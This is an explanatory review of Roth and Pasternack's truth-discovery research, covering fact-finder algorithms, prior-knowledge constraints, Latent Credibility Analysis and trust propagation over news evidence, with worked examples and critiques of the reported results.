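# Dan Roth's research on which sources to trust and which claims to believe

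## Scoring sources and claims together

Truth discovery is the task of working out which of several conflicting claims is true, and how reliable their sources are, when nobody has marked the right answers. For example, two Wikipedia editors may enter different populations for the same city, or two online booksellers may list different authors for the same book. A program that builds a database from such material has to choose one of the conflicting claims, and the only information available may be which source made each claim. Between 2010 and 2013, Dan Roth, a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and his collaborators developed a series of methods for truth discovery.

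Jeff Pasternack, Roth's doctoral student, co-wrote the papers on algorithms with him. *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)* (2010) introduced three new algorithms and a way to add what the user already knows. Two 2011 papers, *Generalized Fact-Finding* and *Making Better Informed Trust Decisions with Generalized Fact-Finding*, extended the approach to uncertain claims and to background facts about the sources. Pasternack's thesis, *Knowing Who to Trust and What to Believe* (2012), added a family of probabilistic models, published as *Latent Credibility Analysis* (2013). V.G. Vinod Vydiswaran worked with Roth and ChengXiang Zhai on claims in ordinary prose, such as news stories and posts in medical forums.

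### From voting to fact-finders

In this work, a source is anyone or anything that asserts a claim, such as an author, a website or a Wikipedia editor. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "Denver had 598,707 inhabitants in 2008". Claims that cannot be true together, such as "John was born in 1960" and "John was born in 1965", form a mutual exclusion set. Pasternack and Roth assume that each set contains exactly one true claim. A method's accuracy is the share of sets in which it selects that claim, excluding sets with only one claim because they offer no choice.

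The method assumes that each set of competing claims contains a true one. If John was born in 1962 but the sources give only 1960 and 1965, the method will still select one of those years. Pasternack and Roth excluded every set without a true claim from their experiments, so their accuracy figures do not include these errors.

The baseline is voting, which selects the claim that the most sources assert. It treats all sources as equally trustworthy, so if one editor copies a figure from the census and two others guess, voting selects the guessed figure whenever the two guesses agree.

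Fact-finders trust some sources more than others. A fact-finder gives each source a trust score and each claim a belief score, and computes each from the other. It starts with an initial belief score for every claim, uses those scores to calculate how much to trust each source, and then uses the trust scores to calculate new belief scores. It repeats these steps until the scores settle or a fixed number of rounds has passed (20 in the 2010 experiments), then selects the claim with the highest belief score in each set. In most fact-finders, neither score is a probability. A source with a trust score of 6 ranks above a source with a score of 3, but the numbers mean little beyond that ranking.

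What distinguishes one fact-finder from another is its pair of update rules. Sums, the simplest, adapts Hubs and Authorities, an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg published in 1999 for ranking web pages. Kleinberg gave a page a high hub score if it linked to good authorities, and a high authority score if good hubs linked to it. With sources in the place of hubs and claims in the place of authorities, the rules become:

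- T(s) = the sum of B(c) over all claims c that source s asserts
- B(c) = the sum of T(s) over all sources s that assert claim c

Here T is trust and B is belief. Every belief starts at 0.5. In each round, the program divides every trust score by the largest trust score and every belief by the largest belief, because the sums would otherwise grow without limit.

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2008, comes closer to probability. In its simple version the rules are:

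- T(s) = the average of B(c) over the claims that s asserts
- B(c) = 1 − the product of (1 − T(s)) over the sources that assert c

If T(s) is the chance that a source is right, and the sources err independently, the product of 1 − T(s) over the sources is the chance that all of them are wrong, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one is right. The starting belief in a claim is one divided by the number of claims in its set. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes the full version, which also lets similar values support each other and applies a damping factor in case the sources are not independent.

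### Three new update rules

Pasternack and Roth saw a fault in each way of computing trust. Averaging overrates sources with few claims: a source that is right nine times in ten over a hundred claims deserves more trust than one with the same record over ten, yet the averages are equal. Summing overrates prolific sources, since a source that is right one time in ten can climb to the top by asserting enough. Average·Log is a compromise between the two. It keeps the belief rule of Sums and sets

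- T(s) = log n(s) × the average of B(c) over the claims that s asserts,

where n(s) is the number of claims the source makes. Suppose true claims had belief 1 and false ones 0. Under Sums a source with a thousand claims and 10% accuracy would score 100, against 9 for a source with ten claims and 90% accuracy. Under Average·Log, with natural logarithms, the careless source scores 0.69 and the careful one 2.07.

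Investment works differently. Each source splits its trust score equally among its claims, so a source with trust 1 and four claims puts a stake of 0.25 on each. If X(c) is the total stake on a claim, then

- B(c) = X(c) raised to the power 1.2
- new T(s) = the sum, over the claims of s, of B(c) × (the stake of s in c ÷ X(c))

Each source thus receives a share of a claim's belief in proportion to the trust it invested in that claim. Because of the exponent, the return on each unit of trust grows with the total invested in the claim, X, and equals X to the power 0.2. Before the scores are rescaled, a unit therefore doubles when the total is 32 and comes back unchanged when the total is 1. Sources gain trust by making claims that other trusted sources also make. Making many claims gives a source no automatic advantage, because each new claim reduces the trust it invests in the others.

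PooledInvestment keeps Investment's stakes and trust rule but applies the growth within each mutual exclusion set. It raises beliefs to the power of 1.4, then scales them back so that the set's total belief stays the same. A claim can therefore gain belief only if its rivals lose it. Under plain Investment, belief in a heavily backed claim that nobody disputes can keep growing and raise the trust in every source that made it; pooling prevents this. The 2010 paper explains what problem a method is meant to fix only for Average·Log, so the purposes of the two investment rules have to be inferred from their arithmetic. The paper's printed formula for PooledInvestment also doesn't quite match its text. It multiplies each claim's stake by that claim's share of the set's total after growth, so two rivals with a stake of 1 each end up with 0.5 each, which halves the belief in the set.

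### A worked example

Suppose there are five sources. A asserts x, p and q, D and E assert p and q, and B and C assert only y. Claims x and y cannot both be true, and no source disputes p or q. Voting selects y over x by two votes to one.

Under Sums, with all beliefs at 0.5, A gets a trust score of 1.5, D and E get 1, and B and C get 0.5. Dividing by the largest score leaves A with 1, D and E with 0.67, and B and C with 0.33. Belief in x is then 1, belief in y is 0.67, and p and q reach 2.33 each. Dividing by the largest belief gives 0.43 for x and 0.29 for y, so Sums selects x. More rounds widen the gap. B and C share no claim with anyone else, and the larger cluster around p and q reinforces itself until belief in y falls to zero. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, worked out the limit for their own four-source network, where the one source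 that agreed with nobody likewise ended with a trust score of exactly zero. They also showed that Sums violates some of the basic conditions they expect any reasonable method to meet.

Average·Log penalizes B and C more heavily from the start. Each makes only one claim, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so their trust scores are 0. Even if ten thousand such sources asserted y, its belief score would stay at 0.

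Simple TruthFinder starts x and y at 0.5 and the undisputed p and q at 1. A's trust is the average of 0.5, 1 and 1, or 0.83, and B and C have 0.5 each. Belief in x is therefore 0.83, and belief in y is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. x again scores higher, but the two beliefs add up to 1.58, and the probabilities of two rival claims cannot total more than 1. Pasternack and Roth raised this objection in 2013. Rescaling the beliefs does not easily fix the problem, because each source's trust is an average of those same beliefs.

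If all five sources begin with equal trust, both investment rules choose the same claim as voting in the first round. A must divide its trust among three claims, while B and C each invest all of theirs in y.

The example doesn't show whether x is true. A outranks B and C only because A also asserted p and q, which count in A's favour only because nobody contradicted them. Trusting A more on that basis is sensible if p and q were hard to find out, but not if everyone knows them.

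### Results on Wikipedia and on synthetic data

Pasternack and Roth drew two datasets from infoboxes, the panels of structured facts beside Wikipedia articles, using the site's full edit history up to January 2008. The city dataset has 44,761 claims about the population of a place in a given year, and its test set is 308 facts from the US census. The 2010 paper reports 4,107 authors for these claims, while the 2011 and 2013 papers report 171,171 editors for the same number of claims. The biography dataset has 129,847 claimed birth dates, 34,201 death dates, and about 20,000 claims about parents, children and spouses. Its test set is 2,685 dates on which several outside repositories agreed.

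They built a third dataset to see what happens when authorship is certain and claims are plentiful. It covers the populations of 100 real cities over nine years, with one to ten claims per city per year from a pool of 100 invented authors, or about fifty claims per author. Each author had a fixed accuracy drawn at random between 0 and 100%. When authors were wrong, they gave one of four false figures, drawn from between 50% and 150% of the true population.

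The table gives accuracy in percent, with no prior knowledge added. 3-Estimates is an algorithm by Alban Galland and colleagues that also scores the difficulty of claims.

| Method | City populations | Synthetic populations | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 81.49 | 73.45 | 89.80 |
| Sums | 81.82 | 87.76 | 89.53 |
| 3-Estimates | 81.49 | 84.87 | 89.80 |
| TruthFinder (simple) | 82.79 | 56.12 | 73.04 |
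| TruthFinder (full) | 84.42 | 87.07 | 90.09 |
| Average·Log | 80.84 | 90.23 | 89.24 |
| Investment | 87.99 | 89.41 | 88.34 |
| PooledInvestment | 80.19 | 90.00 | 90.01 |

Fact-finding improved most on voting in the synthetic data, by up to 17 points. Authors in that data differ enormously in accuracy, and each has a long record from which a method can tell them apart. The gains on real data were smaller. On biographies, the best method beat voting by 0.29 points, or eight dates out of 2,685. On cities, Investment answered 20 more of the 308 questions correctly than voting did, but two of the three new algorithms did slightly worse than voting.

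The collapse of simple TruthFinder on two datasets probably comes from its product rule. Three sources with a trust of 0.8 give a claim a belief of 0.992, and five such sources give a rival claim 0.9997. Nearly all belief scores end up close to 1, and so do the trust scores, so the method can no longer distinguish good sources and claims from bad ones.

The 2010 paper gives no confidence intervals. It also has no paired comparison, which could have separated the methods more sharply because they all answered the same questions. When Pasternack and Roth ran the city test again in 2013, on 274 facts, they reported 95% intervals of four to five points on either side of each score. Intervals that wide cover most of the differences in the city column. Investment's lead of 6.5 points is harder to dismiss as noise, but it depended on stopping after 20 rounds.

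Some choices behind the table also needed labelled answers, which the task supposedly lacks. An editor who changes a city's page but not its population figure may or may not be endorsing that figure. Pasternack and Roth counted only edits to the figure itself as endorsements for cities, but any edit to the page for biographies, because those rules performed best. In 2013 they conceded that one can rarely tell which exponent will suit Investment before trying values on labelled data.

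No method wins in all three columns, and larger comparisons later had the same result. Waguih and Berti-Équille tested twelve truth-discovery algorithms on synthetic and real data and found none that consistently beat the rest. They also argued that the usual test sets, which generally cover less than a tenth of the data, are too small to rank methods. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compared methods including Sums and all three Illinois algorithms, used synthetic data to show that sparse answer keys bias such evaluations. The 308 census facts are a sparse answer key of this kind. They support the conclusion that weighing sources can beat counting them, but are much weaker evidence for preferring one weighing rule over another.

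### How the loop goes wrong

Sources with short records remain a problem under every rule. Average·Log avoids overrating them by ignoring sources with a single claim, which is a serious drawback when each source makes few claims, as Singleton and Booth note is generally true of truth-discovery data. Using a single trust score also assumes that a source is equally reliable on every subject. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists this among the assumptions that most methods share. A single score would misrepresent an editor who knows the towns of Illinois well but guesses about those in Brazil.

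Most fact-finders also give sources too much credit for easy claims. Stating the population of Mars earns a source as much credit as stating the population of Mumbai, even though it takes no expertise. *Researchers Win Best Paper for Work on Trust Metrics for Information Networks* (Komlanc, 2011) describes a political example from Roth and Pasternack's winning paper. Sarah writes that John is running against her, that he spent $100,000 of public money on travel, and that he voted to "confiscate" private wealth. The first statement is true but everybody knows it, so it should not raise her credibility. The other two are slanted, because the travel spending is normal for John's office and the "confiscation" is taxation.

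3-Estimates addresses the problem by adding a third set of numbers to the loop, an error factor for the difficulty of each claim, so a source gains more for being right where others are wrong. The idea is sound, but it helped little in the 2010 tests. 3-Estimates matched voting to two decimal places on cities and biographies, and trailed Sums on the synthetic data.

Copying does more damage because it violates the assumption that makes agreement informative, which is that sources make their claims independently. If ten websites reproduce one site's mistake, a fact-finder counts eleven agreeing sources, raises its belief in the mistake, and then raises its trust in all eleven. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate this in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others have copied from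 a fourth, which is wrong about three of the researchers. Voting gets those three wrong, and TruthFinder accepts every claim from the copied source.

Their remedy, an algorithm called AccuVote, uses the fact that shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers are. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.2² ÷ 100, or 0.0004. For a copier and its original, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. The probability of a shared correct answer rises only from 0.64 to 0.77. AccuVote uses such ratios to estimate the probability that one source depends on another, and gives less weight to the votes of probable copiers. Identifying shared errors requires knowing the correct answers,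 so AccuVote estimates dependence, accuracy and truth together in one loop.

Dong and colleagues then simulated a world in which 80% of the sources were copiers. Methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying, including TruthFinder, did worse than plain voting, because copies of a source made it look accurate. In real listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, voting found the right authors for 71% of the 100 books checked against their covers, TruthFinder for 83%, and AccuVote for 87%. Ignoring copying therefore does not make such methods worse than voting on every real dataset.

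Pasternack and Roth left AccuVote out of their 2010 experiments because, they said, its model of repeated copying between sources did not apply to their data. That is plainly right for the synthetic authors, who choose their figures independently, but less clear for Wikipedia, where an editor sees the existing figure before deciding whether to change it. Under the loose counting rule for biographies, an editor who corrects a spouse's name also counts as asserting the birth date already on the page. In 2013 Pasternack and Roth tested their new models on bookseller listings, where they described stores copying from one another. They treated such stores as guessers who follow the crowd, and left explicit detection of copying to future work.

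## Adding prior knowledge and turning scores into probabilities

A fact-finder uses only the record of which source made which claim. Its user usually knows more, for example that Los Angeles has more people than Wichita, or that nobody dies before being born. In 2010 Pasternack and Roth devised a way to add such prior knowledge to any fact-finder. They write the knowledge as logic, turn it into linear constraints, and change the fact-finder's belief scores as little as possible to satisfy those constraints.

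### From logic to a linear program

Suppose the user knows that Tom is older than John, but sources disagree about whether Tom is 30 or 40 and whether John is 25 or 35. Only the combination of Tom at 30 and John at 35 breaks this rule, so for these four claims the rule amounts to "if Tom is 30, then John is 25".

Each claim c gets a variable v(c) between 0 and 1, which stands roughly for the probability that the claim is true. The variables in a mutual exclusion set must add up to 1. The program then rewrites every rule as a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its parts does. "If Tom is 30, then John is 25" becomes "John is 25, or Tom is not 30". For each clause the program requires

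- the sum of v(c) over the claims that the clause asserts + the sum of 1 − v(c) over the claims that it denies ≥ 1

Here that means v(John is 25) + 1 − v(Tom is 30) ≥ 1, or more simply v(John is 25) ≥ v(Tom is 30).

The linear constraints can be weaker than the logic they represent. "If x then y" and "x or y" together imply that y is true, but the linear versions allow x and y to both be 0.5. Roth and others had earlier avoided this by using integer linear programs, in which every variable must be 0 or 1. Those programs enforce the logic exactly, but no known method solves all of them in polynomial time. They also assign all the belief in a set of competing claims to one claim, even if another is nearly as credible. Pasternack and Roth accepted the looser constraints in return for speed and graded beliefs.

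### Moving beliefs as little as possible

Many sets of values may satisfy the constraints, and the program looks for the one closest to what the fact-finder produced. It first converts each belief score into a number of votes, which for most fact-finders is just the score itself. A claim's starting value is its share of the votes in its mutual exclusion set. A cost function called VoteDistance then sets the price of moving away from that share:

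- raising v(c) costs the number of votes for c's rivals, per unit of increase
- lowering v(c) costs the number of votes for c, per unit of decrease

Suppose the fact-finder gives "Tom is 30" 6 votes and "Tom is 40" 4, and gives "John is 25" 3 votes and "John is 35" 7. Without the rule, it would select 30 for Tom and 35 for John, which cannot both be right. The constraint requires v(John is 25) to be at least as large as v(Tom is 30). These values start at 0.3 and 0.6, their shares of the votes, so the program has to close a gap of 0.3.

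Shifting belief from "Tom is 30" to "Tom is 40" carries a penalty of 12 per unit, 6 for the decrease and 6 for the increase. Shifting belief from "John is 35" to "John is 25" carries a penalty of 14 per unit, 7 for each. The program therefore changes only Tom's values, shifting 0.3 units for a total penalty of 3.6 instead of 4.2. Tom's values become 0.3 for 30 and 0.7 for 40, so the program selects 40 as his age.

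Pasternack and Roth then converted the new values back into belief scores with a rule called Vote Loss, under which a claim can lose votes but never gain them. "Tom is 30" drops from 6 votes to 3, while "Tom is 40" keeps its 4, because finding one age implausible should not make the other more credible than claims about other people. The alternative rule keeps the total number of votes in each set constant, so "Tom is 40" would rise to 7. It did slightly worse on average.

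Sometimes no choice of claims satisfies the rules. For example, Tom may have to be older than John when the sources give only 30 as Tom's age and 35 as John's. The program therefore adds an "Unknown" claim to each mutual exclusion set, which can be chosen when the right answer is missing. A solution then always exists, unless the user asserts a direct contradiction, such as that Sam is both 50 and 60.

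Unknown can also have a fixed number of votes, which sets the minimum evidence needed to accept a claim. If "Kim is 30" has 5 votes, "Kim is 35" has 3 and Unknown has 6, the program treats Kim's age as unknown. Pasternack and Roth set these fixed votes to zero in their experiments and, if Unknown still ranked first, used the second-ranked claim instead. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well the method detects when it lacks an answer.

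### Correcting every round or once at the end

The program can correct the beliefs in every round, before the fact-finder recalculates trust, or only once, after the last round. Correcting them in every round lets prior knowledge, true or false, affect claims it doesn't directly cover. If the rule about Tom and John raises belief in "Tom is 40" above belief in the competing claim, the sources that said 40 gain trust, which raises belief in their claims about other people.

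The rule that cities grow over time is often false. Applying it in every round cut Investment's accuracy on the Wikipedia city populations from 87.99% to 85.39%, a loss of eight questions out of 308. Investment's accuracy rose to 89.29%, a gain of four questions, when the rule was applied only once, at the end, but this lowered the scores of Sums, 3-Estimates and Average·Log. True comparisons between pairs of cities were more useful. With 2,500 of them applied at the end, Investment reached 89.94%, and with 10,000 it reached 90.91%.

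On the synthetic populations, a rule that no city's population changes by more than 8% in a year raised the accuracy of voting from 73.45% to 88.31%. The same rule had almost no effect on the Wikipedia data, because few cities there have claims for several years, and those that do are mostly large ones whose correct figure already has overwhelming support. False figures were also easier to rule out in the synthetic data, because most were far from the true population. Pasternack and Roth acknowledged that the gain would shrink if the errors were smaller.

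Prior knowledge made far more difference in a test on spelling. Pasternack and Roth collected articles from the British National Corpus, the *Washington Post* and Reuters, and treated an author's use of "colour" or "color" as a claim that this spelling is correct. The task was to find the British spelling of 694 words. American spellings dominated the articles, so voting got only 13.54% right and PooledInvestment 9.65%.

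They then added general rules. If a spelling of at least four letters appears inside a longer word, as "colour" does in "colourful", either both are correct or neither is. The program also broke chains of such links that connected rival spellings of the same word. With these rules alone, PooledInvestment fell to 6.2%, because the links made it better at finding the majority's spellings. Giving it 100 British spellings without the rules also failed, at 8.86%. With the rules and 100 words, it reached 80.68%, and with 200 words it reached 84.86%.

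Most of that improvement came from correcting the beliefs in every round. When the program corrected them only at the end, PooledInvestment scored 29.95%. Voting, which has no trust scores, scored 35.10% with the same rules and words. The likely explanation is that the known words raised trust in authors who write British English, and this trust then settled words that no rule linked to the original 100. But the effect depended heavily on the fact-finder. Investment reached 73.59%, while Sums and Average·Log stayed below 33%.

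### Is truth relative to the user?

Pasternack and Roth present the spelling test as a case in which the user's truth differs from the majority's. They opened the 2010 paper with a similar example. One author says that Mumbai is the largest city in the world and another says Seoul, but they may disagree only about whether a "city" includes its suburbs. Authors and users rarely state their definition, but a user who supplies the populations of a few cities reveals which one he means, and the program can then favour sources that share it. Pasternack and Roth concluded from this that "truth is not objective". Pasternack repeated the claim in his thesis, writing that truth depends on a person's prior knowledge and beliefs.

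In both the city and spelling examples, the user's knowledge identifies the question, and the answer to that question is the same for everyone. Once someone defines "city", whether Mumbai is the largest no longer depends on who asks. "Colour" is the usual British spelling for American readers too, which is why a fixed list of 694 answers could serve as the test. The experiment shows that a few examples can be enough to recover a convention that most sources don't follow, but not that facts vary from user to user.

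The difference matters because the linear program treats a user's mistakes the same way as a user's definitions. If someone supplied a hundred false birth dates, applying them in every round would raise trust in the sources that made the same errors, much as a language model that agrees with its users can reinforce their mistakes. Fact-finders without prior knowledge have a related weakness. In *Truth Discovery*, Singleton (2020) warned that such algorithms may find only consensus among sources, and that it is unclear in what sense their results are true. Prior knowledge lets the user select a different consensus, but whether it is closer to the truth depends on whether the user was right.

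### Weighted links between sources and claims

The linear program leaves the record of who claimed what untouched. An ordinary fact-finder treats that record as certain: a source either made a claim or did not. In practice, a program that extracts claims from text may be unsure whether "Shakespeare" means the playwright or his father, and an author may say that he is only 70% sure of a date. Generalized fact-finding, which Pasternack and Roth introduced in 2011, gives each link between a source and a claim a weight:

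- weight = (the extractor's probability that the source made the claim × the certainty that the source expressed) + a term for similar claims + a term for the source's group or attributes

If the extractor is 80% sure of its reading and the author is 70% sure of the date, the product is 0.56. The similarity term gives a source partial credit for values close to its own, since someone who reports a population of 100,000 disagrees less with 101,000 than with 200,000. The Sums fact-finder then multiplies each belief or trust score by the weight of the link before adding the scores, and most other fact-finders need similarly small changes. Groups of sources can also form an extra layer of the network, so that evidence about one member affects the trust scores of the others.

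Weights also gave a better way to handle Wikipedia edits that leave the population figure unchanged. Pasternack and Roth chose weights for these edits using 208 of the 308 known answers, rather than counting the edits fully or not at all, and tested on the other 100. Investment's accuracy averaged 90.00% over ten random splits, compared with 87.99% for the unweighted version on the full test set. An extra layer that separated administrators, blocked users and everyone else gave 89.61% and needed no known answers.

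### Latent Credibility Analysis

Even with these additions, a trust score of 6 means little on its own. Pasternack and Roth raised this problem in 2013 and proposed Latent Credibility Analysis (LCA), which instead explicitly models how sources come to make their claims. LCA treats the true claim in each mutual exclusion set as an unobserved variable and uses what the sources said to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

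In SimpleLCA, each source s has an honesty H(s), which is the probability that it asserts the true claim. Otherwise it picks one of the false claims at random. If a set contains n claims, then

- P(c is true) is proportional to the prior probability of c × the product of H(s) over the sources that assert c × the product of (1 − H(s)) ÷ (n − 1) over the sources that assert a rival of c

"Honesty" is a loose term here, since a well-meaning source that is often wrong also has a low value.

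In a simple example, two rival claims, x and y, have equal prior probabilities. Source A, with an honesty of 0.9, says x. Sources B and C, each with an honesty of 0.6, say y. If x is true, the probability of these three statements is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If y is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of x is therefore 0.144 ÷ 0.180 = 0.8, although a majority vote would select y.

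The honesty values are unknown, so the program estimates them with expectation-maximization, a standard method for models with unobserved variables. It calculates the probability of each claim from the current honesty values, then chooses new honesty values that best fit those probabilities, and repeats. If all honesty values are equally likely beforehand, a source's new honesty is the average probability of its claims, as in TruthFinder. Unlike in TruthFinder, the probabilities of rival claims add up to 1.

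Those probabilities still depend on the model's assumptions. If C had copied B, the two should count as one source, and the probability of x would be 0.86. The experiments measured only how often the most probable claim was true, not whether claims given a probability of 0.8 were true 80% of the time.

Pasternack and Roth proposed three more models, each with a different account of why sources are wrong.

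GuessLCA assumes that a source with honesty H knows and states the truth with probability H and otherwise guesses. The user has to supply the probability of each guess, for instance by assuming that guessers follow the crowd. This lets the model account for how easy a claim is to guess. Suppose 90% of sources give the right answer. A source with an honesty of 0.5 will give it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, but a pure guesser will give it with probability 0.9, so being right is only weak evidence of honesty. If only 10% of sources give the right answer, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.1, and being right is strong evidence of honesty. The model's weakness is that it assumes no source does worse than guessing, but an editor who always enters the metropolitan area's population instead of the city's may be wrong every time.

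MistakeLCA adds D, the probability that a source knows the answer. A source tells the truth only if it intends to and knows the answer, which has probability H × D. D can be the same everywhere or differ between mutual exclusion sets, in which case it measures how hard each question is. The model can also give some errors, such as writing 45 for 46, a higher probability than others.

LieLCA separates ignorance from dishonesty. A source that doesn't know the answer guesses, while a dishonest source that knows it chooses among the false claims according to a separate distribution of lies. D can also vary by source. A "lie" in this model doesn't require intent to deceive. The editor who consistently uses metropolitan populations counts as lying if the answer key uses city limits, although under the 2010 paper's approach this would be a different definition.

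### How the models compared with fact-finders

Pasternack and Roth tested the models on four datasets. For books, 894 websites named the authors, and Pasternack and Roth checked these claims against the covers of 605 books. The city populations came from Wikipedia, as before. For stocks, about 4,000 analysts made buy or sell recommendations, which Pasternack and Roth treated as claims about whether a stock would beat the S&P 500 index over the next 60 days. In the Supreme Court data, 1,138 people, mostly law students, predicted the outcomes of 53 cases. Pasternack and Roth also gave the methods some known outcomes for stocks and court cases, which the fact-finders used through the linear program.

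The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals for the best method of each kind.

| Dataset | Voting | Best fact-finder | Best LCA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 84.95 | PooledInvestment, 87.72 ± 2.62 | LieLCA (D varies by source), 90.83 ± 2.30 |
| City populations | 79.93 | TruthFinder, 85.04 ± 4.22 | MistakeLCA (D varies by question), 86.13 ± 4.09 |
| Stocks | 47.14 | Investment, 51.61 ± 4.14 | LieLCA (one D for all), 57.86 ± 4.09 |
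| Supreme Court | 54.72 | PooledInvestment, 77.36 ± 11.27 | GuessLCA, 88.68 ± 8.53 |

The lead on city populations is three facts out of 274, which is not statistically significant. Pasternack and Roth call the other three leads statistically significant but do not name their test. If the two scores in each row came from independent samples, only the difference on stocks would be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, though a paired test might be more sensitive.

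A different model performs best on each dataset, so choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates LCA's performance. Pasternack and Roth argue that domain knowledge can guide the choice. For example, some booksellers habitually garble authors' names and others copy the prevailing listing, which fits LieLCA with a separate D for each source. But the wrong choice can perform badly. MistakeLCA with a separate D for each question came first on city populations but last among the LCA models on stocks, where it scored 50.89%.

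GuessLCA allows a fairer comparison because it is a single model that ran on all four datasets. It beat the best fact-finder on books, stocks and court cases, and trailed TruthFinder by four facts on populations. It took 40 seconds to run on the population data, compared with about 20 minutes for LieLCA.

The population result also depends on when the fact-finders stop. Investment scored 86.86% after 20 rounds, higher than any LCA model, but fell to 75.55% once its scores had settled. Pasternack and Roth used the lower figure, reasoning that someone without labelled answers cannot know when to stop. Their rule is sensible, but it casts doubt on the gains Investment made from prior knowledge on the same data in 2010, because those runs stopped after exactly 20 rounds.

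Waguih and Berti-Équille later tested SimpleLCA and GuessLCA independently, but not the two more elaborate models. On Wikipedia populations, they scored 83.7% and 82.4%, against 82.1% for voting and 85.1% for TruthFinder. On flight times and gates from 38 sources, both did worse than voting, at 68.0% and 78.7% against 82.1%, while a method from Dong and colleagues that accounts for copying reached 91.1%. Both LCA models also failed with more than 5,000 sources, because the product of so many probabilities became too small for the computer to represent. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities would avoid this.

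## Judging claims made in news and medical forums

Fact-finders start from a list of which source made which claim. Wikipedia infoboxes and booksellers' listings nearly provide such a list, but most sources write prose. A patient who tells a forum that her knees have been much better since she took up swimming gives evidence that exercise treats arthritis, but never states that claim. Generalized fact-finding allows for uncertainty in extracting claims from sentences, but there must still be a claim to extract. In *Content-driven Trust Propagation Framework*, Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth (2011) instead let the user supply the claim, used a search engine to find relevant passages, and included those passages in the calculation.

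### Three kinds of claim

The way to check a claim depends partly on its type. In *Gauging the Internet Doctor* (2011), Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth distinguished three types. A physical claim concerns something measurable, such as the height of a mountain, and is trustworthy if it matches the measurement. A consensual claim, such as that species evolved, is one that experts in a field accept unless strong evidence contradicts it. A perceived claim, such as that a film is worth seeing, expresses a preference or opinion, so it has no single right answer.

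Claims about city populations, birth dates and book authors are physical. Vydiswaran and colleagues treated medical claims as consensual, and thought that most disputes about trust arise over consensual claims. Patients rarely have an expert to ask, and self-proclaimed experts offer evidence of their own. The boundary between physical and consensual claims is not sharp, though. A trial can measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but a patient has to rely on the people who ran it. The distinction therefore has more to do with how a reader can check a claim than with what makes it true.

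### Adding a layer of evidence

The content-driven framework has three layers: sources, pieces of evidence and claims. A piece of evidence, such as a news story or a forum post, links one source to one claim and has a quality score, Q(e), between 0 and 1. Sums and TruthFinder have only the outer two layers, so they cannot distinguish a source's careful report from its passing remark. The framework repeats three updates:

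- B(c) = the average of Q(e) × T(s) over the pieces of evidence for c, where s is the source of e
- T(s) = the average of B(c) over the claims for which s gives evidence
- new Q(e) = μ × old Q(e) + (1 − μ) × T(s)

As before, B is belief and T is trust. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the quality score keeps its previous value instead of moving toward the source's trust score.

Suppose sources A and B both start with a trust score of 0.5. A has evidence of quality 0.9 for claim 1 and 0.8 for claim 2, and B has evidence of quality 0.3 for claim 1. Claim 1's score is the average of 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.3 × 0.5, which is 0.30. Claim 2's score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. A's trust score becomes the average of 0.30 and 0.40, or 0.35, and B's becomes 0.30.

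B ends up almost level with A, even though its evidence is much weaker, because the second rule gives every source on a claim the same credit for it. A's strong evidence for claim 1 raises B's credit, and B's weak evidence lowers A's.

The rules also don't count contradicting evidence against a claim. Vydiswaran and colleagues define evidence as something that supports or contradicts a claim, but if B's article rebutted claim 1, the calculation would be the same, and a better rebuttal would raise belief in the claim further.

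Another gap appears in the second round. With μ at 0.5, the claims score only 0.15 and 0.20, and every score shrinks toward zero in later rounds because the rules multiply numbers below 1 and never scale them back up. Yet the paper reports final claim scores between 0.44 and 0.65, and convergence within three to five rounds. The program probably rescaled the scores in a step that the paper leaves out.

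Two additions make more use of the text. One multiplies Q(e) × T(s) by a relevance score from the search engine, so that a story about the claim counts for more than a story that mentions it in passing. The other adjusts each quality score for similar evidence about the same claim:

- adjusted Q(e) = λ × the average of Q(f) × the similarity of e and f, over every other piece f + (1 − λ) × Q(e)

Similarity depends mainly on shared words, with rare words counting for more, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment is meant to give similar articles similar scores even if their sources differ in reputation. But it also lowers an article's score more when the article has less in common with the others. For example, if three articles have quality 0.8, two of them are identical, the third shares no words with them, and λ is 0.5, the identical articles drop to 0.6 and the third drops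 to 0.4. AccuVote, by contrast, gives probable copies less weight.

### The test on political news

Vydiswaran and colleagues tested the framework only on news. Each claim had the form "news coverage of this topic is fair and unbiased", which is not a statement of fact and is closer to a perceived claim than to a physical one. The evidence was 23,164 political stories from NewsTrust, a website whose members rated journalism for accuracy, fairness, depth and other qualities. "Trustworthy" therefore meant fair and accurate in those members' judgment.

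The program converted each story's overall rating, from 1 to 5, into an initial quality score according to where it fell among all the ratings. A story with the average rating, 3.7, started at 0.5. For each of ten topics, such as immigration and health care, the program then retrieved stories and reordered them by the trustworthiness of their sources.

The measure was normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds up the ratings of the stories, with less weight for those further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect order scores 1. The framework averaged 0.915, compared with 0.869 for a two-layer version that gave all stories the same quality and 0.861 for the search engine's own order. The framework came first on eight topics and last on the other two, gay rights and WikiLeaks.

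High scores are easy to reach on this measure when most ratings are close together. For immigration, the search engine listed its top five stories from worst to best, with ratings rising from 3.28 to 3.97, and still scored 0.820. The lead over the two-layer version is also less secure than the paper suggests. Vydiswaran and colleagues call it significant at the 5% level, but their test, applied to the ten published pairs of scores, gives a p-value of about 0.04 if one-sided and 0.08 if two-sided.

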